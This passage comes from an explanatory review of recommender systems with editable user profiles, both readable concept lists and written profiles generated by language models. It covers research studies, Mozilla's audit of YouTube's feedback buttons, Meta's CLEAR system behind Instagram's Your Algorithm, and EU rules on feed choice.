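Mysore and colleagues also asked 20 computer science researchers to use LACE and a simpler system for 20 to 25 minutes each. The simpler system recommended papers similar to those in the user's history, and users could adjust it only by excluding some of those papers. Each history contained 20 to 25 papers, including some unwanted ones.

Participants first edited their LACE profile, deleting an average of five concepts and adding one. They then looked through 30 recommendations, saved the papers that interested them, adjusted the profile and looked again. The table gives the ranking score, out of 100, for the top five recommendations.

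| System | First list | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| LACE | 50.9 | 74.8 |
| Excluding papers | 48.3 | 67.5 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. Crossing out papers worked nearly as well as editing concepts, at least with such a short history. Editing concepts might have a bigger advantage for someone with hundreds of papers.

LACE made its first list after wrong concepts had been removed from the profile, so the improvement from 50.9 to 74.8 doesn't include the effect of removing them. That gain came mainly from people selecting and excluding subjects, about seven times each. The study is therefore better evidence that a readable profile helps people steer recommendations than that it helps them correct mistakes. It also had no group that saw further lists without adjusting anything, so some of the gain could have come from people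 becoming more willing to save papers as the session went on.

### RIMA and the source of an interest

Neither a concept's name nor a statement about a tag fully explains why the system believes it. RIMA, from the same university as CourseMapper, lets users look into this. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Open, Scrutable and Explainable Interest Models for Transparent Recommendation*, describe how it extracts key phrases from a researcher's publications and tweets, then matches them to Wikipedia articles to get a list of interests. Users can add or remove interests and change how much each one counts. They can also choose how much explanation they want:

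- **Basic:** pointing at an interest in a word cloud shows what kind of source it came from.
- **Intermediate:** clicking on it shows the texts it came from, with the phrase highlighted.
- **Advanced:** a flow chart shows how the algorithm infers interests, using a standard example.

Of ten researchers interviewed, two wanted an explanation because their profiles contained wrong or unexpected interests, while others were just curious. The interviewees differed in how much detail they preferred.

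In *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (2022), Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues then had 31 people rate all three levels in a version that recommended papers. Participants rated the basic level best for quickly judging whether the recommendations matched their interests. Most of those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more satisfied with the advanced level, though some were disappointed that it didn't use their own data. The researchers tested six personal traits against seven aims of explanation, so some of the differences between types of people could be due to chance.

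The intermediate level seems the most useful for someone who wants to correct a profile, since it resembles the list of evidence in Kay's user models. A researcher who finds that an interest came from one paper they barely contributed to has a good reason to delete that interest. A general flow chart doesn't show where a particular interest came from, although one participant felt it showed why the system might have made a mistake. Neither study measured whether the extra detail led to better corrections.

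### The price of a readable profile

A profile can express only what its vocabulary covers. Balog and colleagues needed films with at least two reliable tags, which cut their collection from 27,278 films to 5,839. The remaining films had 89% of the ratings, so the loss fell mainly on obscure ones. (Profiles in free text avoid a fixed vocabulary, but it is then less certain that the recommender will act on an edit.)

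Summarizing a history also loses detail. The film system treats every film with a given tag as an equally good example of it, so a mildly violent film counts as much as a very violent one. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues, 2024) compared a concept profile with a plain list of the user's papers in a search engine for four sciences. The list gave slightly better results in all four, such as 0.322 against 0.312 in computer science, but it was longer and more tedious to edit.

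Adding statements recovers some of the detail but gives the user more to check. Fifteen statements may be manageable for someone curious about their profile, but few people would review them regularly. The search engine estimates which searches depend most on the profile, so it could partly reduce this burden by asking for edits only during those searches.

A belief that predicts well but that the user rejects is harder to handle. If the system keeps using it without showing it, the profile is no longer faithful. If the system drops it, the recommendations may get worse by the usual measures, but those measures assume that people want more of what they have rated highly. Someone who denies liking cheesy films may be wrong about how they rated such films in the past and still want to watch fewer of them.

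## Written profiles and whether an edit changes the ranking

A profile in free text can express preferences that a list of tags or concepts can't, such as disliking violent films unless the cinematography is exceptional. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed recommenders whose only information about a user's taste is a short text that the user can read and rewrite. They divided the work into two tasks:

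1. **Writing the profile.** The system turns the user's ratings, reviews or other behaviour into a text of limited length.
2. **Recommending from it.** The system ranks items using that text alone.

In one invented example, a user likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and dislikes *The Hangover*. The system writes that the user likes films about prison and doesn't like romantic comedies, and it recommends *The Green Mile* and *The Waterboy*. The user deletes the part about prison and explains that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy "more refined romantic comedies". The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday*.

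The definition includes a length limit because users have to be able to check the text. A short text can't list every film the user has seen, so the system may need a separate record to avoid recommending those films.

Radlinski and colleagues suggested testing scrutability by measuring whether an edit achieves what the user wanted. Researchers could also compare the edit with the number of ratings the user would have to change for the same effect. The group's own demonstration was much smaller and did not include any edits. They showed LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, three examples of the task and then gave it one-line profiles such as "space exploration movies that are funny", whereas a real person's profile would cover many interests at once. The model suggested *Spaceballs* and *The Martian*, which fit, but for another profile it wrongly described *Se7en* as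 revealing its killer at the beginning.

### User Profile Recommendation

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a recommender along these lines, called User Profile Recommendation. It uses reviews of films and TV programmes from Amazon and of hotels from TripAdvisor, and works in three steps:

1. **Find what matters to the user.** Software picks out one feature from each review, such as "pool" from a sentence praising a hotel's swimming pool. A feature scores highly if the user mentions it often, if their average rating for items with that feature is far from neutral, and if there is enough consistent evidence.
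2. **Write the profile.** A language model with 7 billion parameters, either Llama 2 or Mistral, receives five reviews for each of the top five features. It summarizes them in a paragraph of up to 200 tokens, or about 150 words.
3. **Predict ratings.** GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019, receives the profile and an item's title and predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5. The researchers train it on ratings that users have given. Sorting items by predicted rating produces the recommendations.

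One of the profiles mentions "classic films and directors such as Bergman and Fellini" and a recent interest in films about Elizabeth I.

The predictions were nearly as accurate as those of matrix factorisation. On the Amazon data, their root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, was 0.94 stars, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorisation. Five master's students judged 50 profiles from each dataset. On average, they found 90% of the film profiles relevant to the user's reviews and 75% concise.

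To test edits, Ramos and colleagues chose 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a particular feature, such as comedy, and had a language model add a liking for it. The recommender then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature they tested, in all five repetitions. They allowed the edited profiles up to 300 tokens because the recommendations didn't change under a shorter limit.

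### Edits that raised every genre

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system using the original Llama 2 profiles. After they fixed several faults in the published code, the system was about as accurate as originally reported. Its error on the Amazon data was 0.952 stars, compared with the published 0.944, and training the model from five other random starting points gave similar results.

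To test how an edit changes the predictions, they then wrote three versions of a profile by hand. The original was about romantic comedies, a mild edit added action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and a strong edit made crime and mystery thrillers the favourite genre. The recommender predicted ratings for 330 items from the Amazon catalogue, 110 from each of three genres.

| Genre of the items | Average rating, original profile | Change after the action edit | Change after the crime edit |
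|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised the predicted ratings, but by about the same amount in every genre. Crime gained slightly more than romance from the crime edit, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after that edit, the average romance had a higher predicted rating than the average crime story. The crime share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%, or one item.

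The model clearly uses the profile. Mamie and van den Bergh had it rate 24 items for 25 real profiles and divided the variation in its predictions into three parts. One part came from the item, since some items get high ratings whatever the profile. Another came from the profile, since some profiles lead to high ratings for everything. The rest came from the interaction, which is how much a profile raises the ratings of some items more than others.

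| What the model knew about the item | Item | Profile | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

Editing a profile can change the order of the items only through the interaction between profile and item. If one film has a predicted rating of 4.0 and another 3.6, an edit that adds 0.2 to both leaves the same film on top. The profile explained nearly half of the variation, but mostly by raising or lowering the imagined user's ratings of all items together.

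Another possible explanation was that the model hadn't detected the change of genre in the text. To check this, Mamie and van den Bergh changed the model's internal numbers directly, adding the average difference between crime and romance profiles. A simple classifier applied to those numbers had put the probability that the profile was about crime at 6%, and the change raised it to practically 100%. That rise was partly to be expected, because they had added the same difference that the classifier uses to distinguish the genres. But the crime items moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330, so even a very clear signal about crime had almost no effect on the ranking.

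### Training on items people had already chosen

Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the training data, which contained only items that people had chosen and reviewed. A horror fan who would never watch a romantic comedy doesn't review one, so the data include few examples of people paired with items that don't suit them. The model can predict most ratings well from how generously the user rates and how much people generally like the item.

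The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this weakness, because it also ranks only items that the user chose. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore ran a harder test with 200 users. For each user, they mixed one item the user had liked, held out of that user's training data, with 99 items the user had never rated. The table shows how high each recommender placed the liked item, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance.

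| Recommender | What it learned to do | Position of the liked item |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular items for everyone | – | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Written profile, item titles | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Written profile, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

The recommender with written profiles did worse than showing everyone the same popular items. Matrix factorisation trained on ratings did almost as badly without using any text, which suggests that the training caused the poor results, not the written profile. Training a model to rank chosen items above others forces it to learn who chooses what. Mamie and van den Bergh did not train the profile model this way, but they recommend it as the next step.

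These results also show that editing a profile may have little effect on the ranking, even when the profile is the recommender's only information about the user. The recommender must also have learned to match what the profile describes with the right items.

The edit experiment used only three handwritten profiles and only the Amazon data. The researchers assigned genres automatically from item descriptions, so some labels were probably wrong, which could hide a small effect. The recommender was also very small by current standards. According to the paper's appendix, the default was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 2 only wrote the profiles. A larger model would contain more information about the films, but the same training would still do little to make it use that information. Mamie and van den Bergh also don't report repeating the original edit test, which added a new preference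 to 200 profiles and did change the top ten.

The paper's conclusion presents the profiles as a way for users to steer the predictions towards their real preferences, but the edits the researchers tested left the rankings almost unchanged. The abstract describes that result more accurately than the conclusion does.

### Recommenders trained to respond

Other systems do change their rankings substantially after an edit. Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, combine a written profile with an existing collaborative filter. One part of their system turns a summary of about 170 words into a list of numbers, and the collaborative filter turns the user's ratings into a list of the same length. Training brings the two lists close together, and the system mixes them:

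combined list = *w* × text list + (1 − *w*) × ratings list

The user can set the weight *w* anywhere from 0 to 1. At 1, the recommendations depend only on the text, and at 0 only on the ratings. The system then scores the whole catalogue from the combined list. It is trained to rank items the user liked above everything else, including items the user never chose. User Profile Recommendation does not do this.

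Mixing text and ratings made the recommendations slightly more accurate. Adding text to one of the collaborative filters raised the ranking score for MovieLens users from 0.264 to 0.273 out of 1. Text alone scored 0.262, almost the same as the filter alone, but the gap was larger on Netflix data, where text alone scored 0.496 and the collaborative filter scored 0.540.

In the largest edit that Penaloza and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each summary so that the user's favourite and least favourite genres swapped places. They measured how prominent each genre was in the top 20, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the changes for MovieLens users with three different collaborative filters:

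| Collaborative filter | Rise of the new favourite, text only | Fall of the old favourite, text only | Rise, half text | Fall, half text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-VAE | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| RecVAE | 0.391 | 0.346 | 0.150 | 0.165 |
| MacridVAE | 0.690 | 0.453 | 0.357 | 0.250 |

The same kind of edit had more than three times as much effect on the new favourite with MacridVAE as with Multi-VAE, so a user can't tell from the profile page how much an edit will change their recommendations. Giving half the weight to the ratings also cut the effect by about half or more. At that setting, someone who removes horror from the text will still get recommendations based on their old horror ratings.

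Smaller edits had smaller effects. The researchers picked a film ranked between 100th and 500th for a user and replaced one sentence of the summary with five words about the film's themes. In their examples, *It's a Wonderful Life* rose from 259th to 235th and *Jerry Maguire* from 136th to 108th. The edits worked as intended, but a user who looks only at the first 20 films wouldn't notice the change.

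Text has no clear advantage over a simpler control for adjusting genre preferences. Penaloza and colleagues also built a version whose profile is a list of genre percentages. Swapping two percentages in the RecVAE version raised the new favourite by 0.409 and lowered the old one by 0.336, similar to the effect of rewriting the text. A written profile is worth the extra trouble only if it can also handle preferences that genre sliders can't.

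*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, generates written profiles from the content of trailers, songs or product photographs without using their titles. The researchers tested edits by adding or removing one genre or other attribute at a time, and on MovieLens their system responded more strongly than the one from 2024. However, it was somewhat less accurate than the collaborative filter alone. With Multi-VAE, its ranking score was 0.496 compared with 0.515, and the gap was wider for music, at 0.338 compared with 0.384.

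Music is also hard to describe in words, since two people who both say they like rock may enjoy very different songs. *Audio Prototypical Network For Controllable Music Recommendation* therefore uses a profile made of audio clips that the user can listen to. Each clip stands for one of 80 tags, such as "jazz" or "90s", and has a weight that the user can change. During training, the system incurs a penalty when the weights in the profile don't match the tags of the songs it recommends, which trains it directly to make recommendations that follow the profile.

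Setting a tag's weight to zero in the new system reduced that tag's prominence in the top 20 recommendations by 33.8% on average. The same change had practically no effect in the only comparable earlier model. The tag did not disappear entirely, probably in part because songs have several tags, so someone who removes "jazz" but keeps "instrumental" may still hear instrumental jazz. The new system's ranking score was 0.327, slightly below the 0.343 of the most accurate alternative.

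### Testing preferences beyond genre

*SteerEval* tests profile edits involving 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, writes a profile from 50 films a person has watched. The test then adds a sentence asking for more or less of a genre or type of content. The same model, which hasn't been specially trained as a recommender, scores 100 films using the profile before and after the edit. Half of the films have the genre or warning, and all 100 are about equally popular, so popular films can't dominate the result.

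The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the property ranks above one without it. If the property doesn't affect the ranking, the chance is 50%. The table shows the average change in this chance, in percentage points.

| Property | Asking for more | Asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | +11.0 | −6.5 |
| Content warnings | +3.2 | −1.7 |
| All | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| All, with the property stated in each film's description | +13.0 | −16.8 |

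On average, edits for more of a property moved the ranking in the right direction for 89 of the 94 properties, and edits for less did so for 76. But the effects were small, especially for the warnings. Asking for no films in which the dog dies changed the chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to help someone who wants to avoid them.

The last row of the table shows why. The model normally received only a film's title and a short description, which rarely mentions what happens to the dog. When the researchers added that information, the edits worked much better. A recommender can therefore interpret an edit correctly and still fail to act on it because it lacks the information to identify which films the edit applies to. Users can't tell this from a profile page that accepts any sentence.

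Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because the old text no longer contradicted the new request. Rewriting the profile by hand would be more work than adding a sentence.

*SteerEval* also checks for side effects by measuring where the film the person actually watched next ranks among the 50 films that the edit should affect equally. On average, this film fell by up to 3.4 places, so the edits left most of the person's other preferences intact. But the test used the same ten people for every property, so its averages are less certain than one would expect from 940 combinations of person and property.

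A full test would also include edits that change the wording but not the meaning. Radlinski and colleagues point out that slight changes in wording shouldn't noticeably change the recommendations. If replacing "funny" with "amusing" reshuffles the list as much as replacing "romance" with "crime", the system is responding to the wording more than to the preference.

### Asking for less of something

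Many people will want to edit a profile to stop seeing something, and recommenders handle this less well than an added preference. When Ramos and colleagues changed a liked feature in a profile to a disliked one, that feature's share of the top ten recommendations fell only slightly. The average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, so the recommender had learned from profiles that contained almost only likes.

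An edit can have the opposite of its intended effect. *SteerEval* also tested a faster recommender that turns the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and picks the films whose numbers are closest to the profile's. Adding to a profile that the user did *not* want something made films with it 4.7 percentage points more likely to rank highly. Any mention of a subject, favourable or not, seems to bring the profile closer to films about it.

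Penaloza and colleagues had the same problem with short instructions such as "less horror movies", which tended to bring in more horror. They avoided it by subtracting the instruction's list of numbers from the user's list instead of adding it. In the MacridVAE version, asking for more of a genre raised its prominence by 0.272 on average, and asking for less lowered it by 0.074. A working service would also need software to recognise which instructions are negative.

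Training on dislikes is a more direct solution. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* describes a second version of its system, trained on new profiles that included what people had rated 2 stars or lower. Only this version consistently recommended less horror when "enjoys horror" was changed to "dislikes horror". In the standard version, deleting the mention of horror worked, but stating a dislike did not work reliably. Users would have no reason to expect a stated dislike to have less effect than a deletion.

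### Keeping an edit in place

In all these experiments, researchers or language models made the edits. That makes it easy to test thousands of edits, but language models write in a style similar to the profiles the system learned from, and real users may not. The experiments also didn't test whether people would prefer the new recommendations, which would require blind ratings from people who had edited their own profiles.

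*SteerEval* measures only the immediate effect of an edit, but a profile has to change as the user watches more films. If the system rewrites the profile from the user's whole history, a sentence the user deleted may come back. Radlinski and colleagues suggest keeping statements the user has written or confirmed separate from those the system has inferred. The Meta system described in *CLEAR* (2026) gives explicit edits priority over inferences.

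## Controls on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook

Commercial platforms mostly let people correct recommendations one item at a time, with buttons such as "dislike" and "not interested". Since late 2025, Instagram has also let users view and edit a written list of the interests it attributes to them. Outside researchers have measured how well the buttons work on YouTube. The main evidence on Instagram's list comes from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook.

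### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a large experiment on YouTube's feedback controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "dislike". In the control group it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube recommends without feedback.

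Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 participants from December 2021 to June 2022, only 6,147 of whom rejected a video. The researchers paired each rejected video with YouTube's later recommendations to the same person. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs, and a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented. The rates in the middle column come from Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video.

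| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the judged pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

For most of the study, the researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of predicted similarity, so the sample contained far more similar pairs than a typical feed. The 39% therefore doesn't mean that YouTube users reject two fifths of what they see. When the researchers used a machine learning model to estimate similarity across all the pairs, the control group's rate was about 2.3%. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

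"Don't recommend channel" is the only one of the four controls with a specific stated effect, so a user would expect no further recommendations from a rejected channel. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the rejected video's channel, and the button lowered this to about 0.1%. Some participants may have returned to the channel through a search, which could have led YouTube to recommend it again, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

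Users may still want some videos similar to those they reject. For example, someone who rejects one list of horror films may be happy to see another, and Mozilla acknowledges that pressing a button once needn't suppress a whole topic. The volunteers had also chosen to install a tool called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less content with YouTube than most people. The sample is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many users are dissatisfied, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

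In an example from Mozilla, a participant removed from their history a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. Months later, YouTube was still recommending videos with titles in the same style. The participant couldn't see whether YouTube had treated the removal as a rejection of the channel, of medical stories, or of that one video. Many of the 2,758 people who answered a separate survey described controlling their recommendations by trial and error.

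Convenience also affects how often people give feedback. Participants with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for a group that had only YouTube's own menus. This difference wasn't statistically significant because people varied so much, but it became significant when the researchers left out the heaviest users (50 compared with 23).

YouTube has kept these controls and added broader ones. Since August 2023, people who switch off their watch history and have little earlier history get no recommendations on the homepage. In November 2025, YouTube began testing Your Custom Feed, in which users type a description of what they want to watch. The audit's percentages are from 2022, and the buttons may work better or worse now.

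### How Meta's CLEAR acts on an edit

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes Your Algorithm, a list of the topics Instagram thinks a user cares about, where users can type in topics they want to see more or less of. The system behind it is CLEAR, which Meta's engineers described in October 2026. Parts of CLEAR had been running for more than a year by then, and it now covers four areas of Instagram and Facebook.

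*CLEAR* gives an example of a user who removes "Reality TV" from their interests and adds "Painting". The system handles inferred interests and edits as follows:

1. **Propose interests.** A language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity, chosen to cover many topics, and writes a list of possible interests.
2. **Check them against the history.** For each interest, the system searches the user's own activity for events that support it, such as videos they watched. It discards interests with fewer than three supporting events. If the same events support two interests, it treats them as near-duplicates.
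3. **Show some of them.** The user sees a ranked selection of short labels.
4. **Store the edits separately.** Inferred interests can expire when the user's behaviour changes. "No reality TV" and "painting" stay until the user changes them, and later inferences can't overwrite them.
5. **Find matching videos.** The system searches for "painting" and related phrases, and looks for videos whose learned numbers are close to those for painting. For an interest with supporting events, it also looks for videos that appeal to people who liked the same things.
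6. **Rank them.** Videos about painting get a temporary boost, and the system can reserve a few of the top positions for them. A separate filter removes videos about reality TV.
7. **Limit repetition.** The system counts how many painting videos the user has seen lately, including any that the ordinary recommender chose. It adds fewer when the count is high and more when it falls.

The platform ranks only videos it has already picked as candidates, just as LACE reordered only a collaborative filter's top 100 papers. The extra searches in step 5 matter because they let an edit add videos about painting to those candidates.

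Step 4 addresses the risk that a deleted sentence will come back when the system rewrites the profile. It resembles Kay's practice of recording the source of each belief, except that in CLEAR the user's statement always takes priority over the system's inference.

### What the profile leaves out

The labels CLEAR shows on the screen are only some of the interests that affect a user's recommendations. Meta's ordinary recommenders also still use learned numbers for each user, which nobody can interpret. Two people with identical lists of labels would therefore get different videos. When a user removes "Reality TV", the recommenders may still recommend it because of the learned numbers, so the system also needs a filter to keep it out.

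The check in step 2 makes the interest list more accurate but less complete. Meta's engineers compared the inferred interests with a reference list written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of inferred interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the system found from 46.2% to 28.7%. In another test, 54.4% of the events in users' histories matched at least one of their interests. The interest list has no entry for the other events, so users can't use it to correct what the system infers from them.

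The paper presents the links between interests and past events as a tool for the recommender and doesn't describe showing them to users. Someone who finds "Reality TV" on their list of interests can delete it, but would have to guess which videos it was based on. The research tool RIMA, by contrast, shows users the texts that led to each interest.

### Meta's results

To test the accuracy of the labels, Meta asked 393 users to rate the interests on their lists. They judged about 88.5% of 7,261 interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being personally interested, 29% had been passing interests, and 21% were of no interest to them. In the first group, the system may have recorded the viewing correctly but wrongly inferred an interest from it, since people also watch videos because a friend sent them or because they find it hard to look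 away from an accident.

A list can also be accurate and still omit the things a person cares about most, which ratings of the displayed labels can't reveal.

In Instagram's own logs, among people who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, an average of 79.6% of a user's new interests brought at least one matching video later the same day. A separate AI model rated 87.2% of about 8,000 sampled pairs of recommended videos and interests as matches. Versions of this model had agreed with human judges on 93% to 98% of 137 test pairs.

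Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, since people often add interests that the recommender has already detected. To measure the effect of the system itself, Meta randomly assigned users to five groups and removed one more part of the system in each successive group.

| Part removed, in this order | Fall in same-day matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ranking boost for new interests | 8.7 |
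| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Filtering of unwanted interests | No measurable change |
| Extra searches for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of them | 33.5 |

This is strong evidence that adding an interest substantially affects the recommendations. By comparison, in the 2026 reproduction of User Profile Recommendation, rewriting a profile from romance to crime left the ranking almost unchanged. The figure for each part depends on the order in which the parts were removed, so the figures don't show that the searches matter more than the reserved positions. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that nearly half of new interests would have brought a match without any of these parts. This estimate is rough because the experiment defined a match more narrowly.

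The measure is also easy to satisfy, because one matching video counts as a success even if the user scrolls past it among a hundred others. Meta does report that for 82.6% of eligible users who had declared an interest, those interests made up at least 5% of their recommendations.

### Removing an interest

Meta tested removal in a separate randomised experiment. All users had a filter that blocked videos in the same category as the unwanted interest. For some, the system also ranked similar videos lower. This extra step reduced the share of unwanted interests that reappeared the same day by 11.8%, and the reduction was 24.0% after 28 days.

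These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. If half of all removed interests came back the same day with the filter alone, the extra step would reduce that to about 44%. If only a tenth came back, it would reduce that to about 9%. A user who has just deleted "Reality TV" would be much more satisfied with the second system, but the published figures don't show which is closer to Instagram. These reductions also can't be compared with the 43% that Mozilla measured for YouTube's best button, because Mozilla's control group had no feedback, while Meta's already had a filter.

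### More likes and less viewing time

Meta also compared videos that matched a declared interest with the other recommendations the same people received, and with videos they found through Instagram's search.

| Measure | Against other recommendations | Against search results |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55%, compared with 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points more | 8.4 points fewer |
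| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

People more often liked videos that matched their requests than other recommendations, but they also skipped more of them and watched them for less time. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways, such as length. The matches may also have been poorly tailored at first, because the system had little data on, for example, what sort of painting videos a person enjoys. Or people may ask for videos they think they ought to watch, and then not watch them.

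The last possibility would create a conflict for any platform that ranks videos by how long people watch. Users' edits would appear to make the feed worse by that measure, even if users preferred the result. The paper can't settle this because it doesn't report whether people who edited their interests were more satisfied weeks later, or regretted less of the time they spent. It also doesn't report how many Instagram users have opened or changed the list. All the authors work for Meta, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments without access to the company's systems.

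### Reporters' tests of Your Algorithm

The reporter in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding" and returned to the video feed, where the first clip had that label but showed freestyle skiing. The edit had worked, but Instagram had misclassified the video. Similarly, *SteerEval* found that a recommender can't avoid films in which the dog dies if nothing in its data mentions the dog.

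The same reporter tried to ask for fewer ads. Instagram rejected "ads" with a message that it had found no results, but accepted "sponsored content" and "AI". The reporter suspected that entering "AI" would reduce videos about AI but not videos made with AI. When Instagram accepts a phrase, the user still knows little about what the system will do with it.

In June 2026 Instagram extended the feature to its main feed. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people still couldn't use it to see more posts from the accounts they follow. Meta decides what users can edit, and it has chosen topics. Hutchinson (2026) made a similar complaint in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* about that month's experiments, which included opening the list by dragging down the home screen and placing the controls between videos. These changes make the feature easier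 to find, which may matter a good deal because many of Tutor3's users missed the link at the bottom of every page.

### How people respond to written interests

MovieLens provides better evidence on how many people will edit a summary of their interests. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, gave 1,775 active users a page with three short texts on their recent favourites, long-term likes and long-term dislikes. A language model wrote the texts from each user's ratings. A pop-up announced the page, and a button on the homepage led to it.

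Over eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited a text at least once. They left nearly two thirds of the sentences about long-term likes unchanged, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about dislikes. One user wrote "Reality TV is garbage" in place of a statement that they tended to dislike films with strong female characters, such as those with Sarah Michelle Gellar.

Three researchers had checked 100 sets of summaries against the groups of films they were based on and found 98% factually consistent, but users still rejected many of them. One user explained that they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste. A low rating is also weak evidence of why someone disliked a film, so a model that looks for a common factor may pick out an actor who wasn't the reason.

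Sun and colleagues found that people who edited the texts went on to view and rate more films than those who didn't, after allowing for earlier activity. They suggest that editing encourages people to engage with the site. But users chose whether to edit, and a renewed interest in films might have led some of them to edit, view and rate more. The comparison group contained all the other active users, some of whom may never have opened the page. The edits can't have improved anyone's recommendations, because the researchers kept the texts separate from the MovieLens recommender. Only 26 of the editors completed the final survey, and they were lukewarm about the summaries.

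People responded more favourably to labels written for a large video platform. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which people saw a group of videos they had recently watched and a label that a language model had written for the group. Over 80% thought the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. As with the interests that Instagram's users rejected, an accurate description of what someone watched doesn't always match what they want to see.

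In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to try a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with much more extensive controls. Sliders set how much the app relied on search history, friends' activity and other kinds of data. An icon on each video showed which kind had most influenced the recommendation, and a diary recorded how the user's actions had changed their feed. Participants rated their control at 4.51 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for the recommenders they normally used.

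The mock-up had no working recommender, so participants could rate only what the controls were supposed to do. Some said they would trust a platform more just because the controls existed, even if they never used them or weren't sure what they did. This is a reason to be cautious about using trust as a measure, since a platform could gain it with sliders that do nothing. Participants could read the diary but not change it. Five found it informative, but five complained that it gave them nothing to act on, and some felt watched. One participant called disclosure without the power to change anything an "illusion of control".

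### Turning personalisation off

European Union law doesn't require platforms to offer anything like Your Algorithm. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has two main rules on recommenders.

Article 27 requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service where the content appears. A platform can give every user the same description. For example, it might state that its system considers what a user has watched and liked, which wouldn't help Jane find out why she is seeing Flipper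 films.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, such as a feed of the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how it offered this choice. In October 2025 the Amsterdam district court found that Instagram and Facebook made the unprofiled feed hard to find and switched back to the profiled one when users closed the app or moved to another section. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and keep it on once a Dutch user had chosen it, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The court treated a setting that keeps resetting as a failure to offer a real choice, and the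 same reasoning would apply to a profile page where deleted interests come back.

Similar options are spreading outside Europe. In December 2026 Instagram began letting American teenagers, but not adults, opt out of its algorithm (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general over harms from social media. Australia has consulted on requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Meta earns money from engagement, so a fall in it doesn't by itself show that users are worse off. The drop in satisfaction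 would be a better argument if independent researchers could confirm it.

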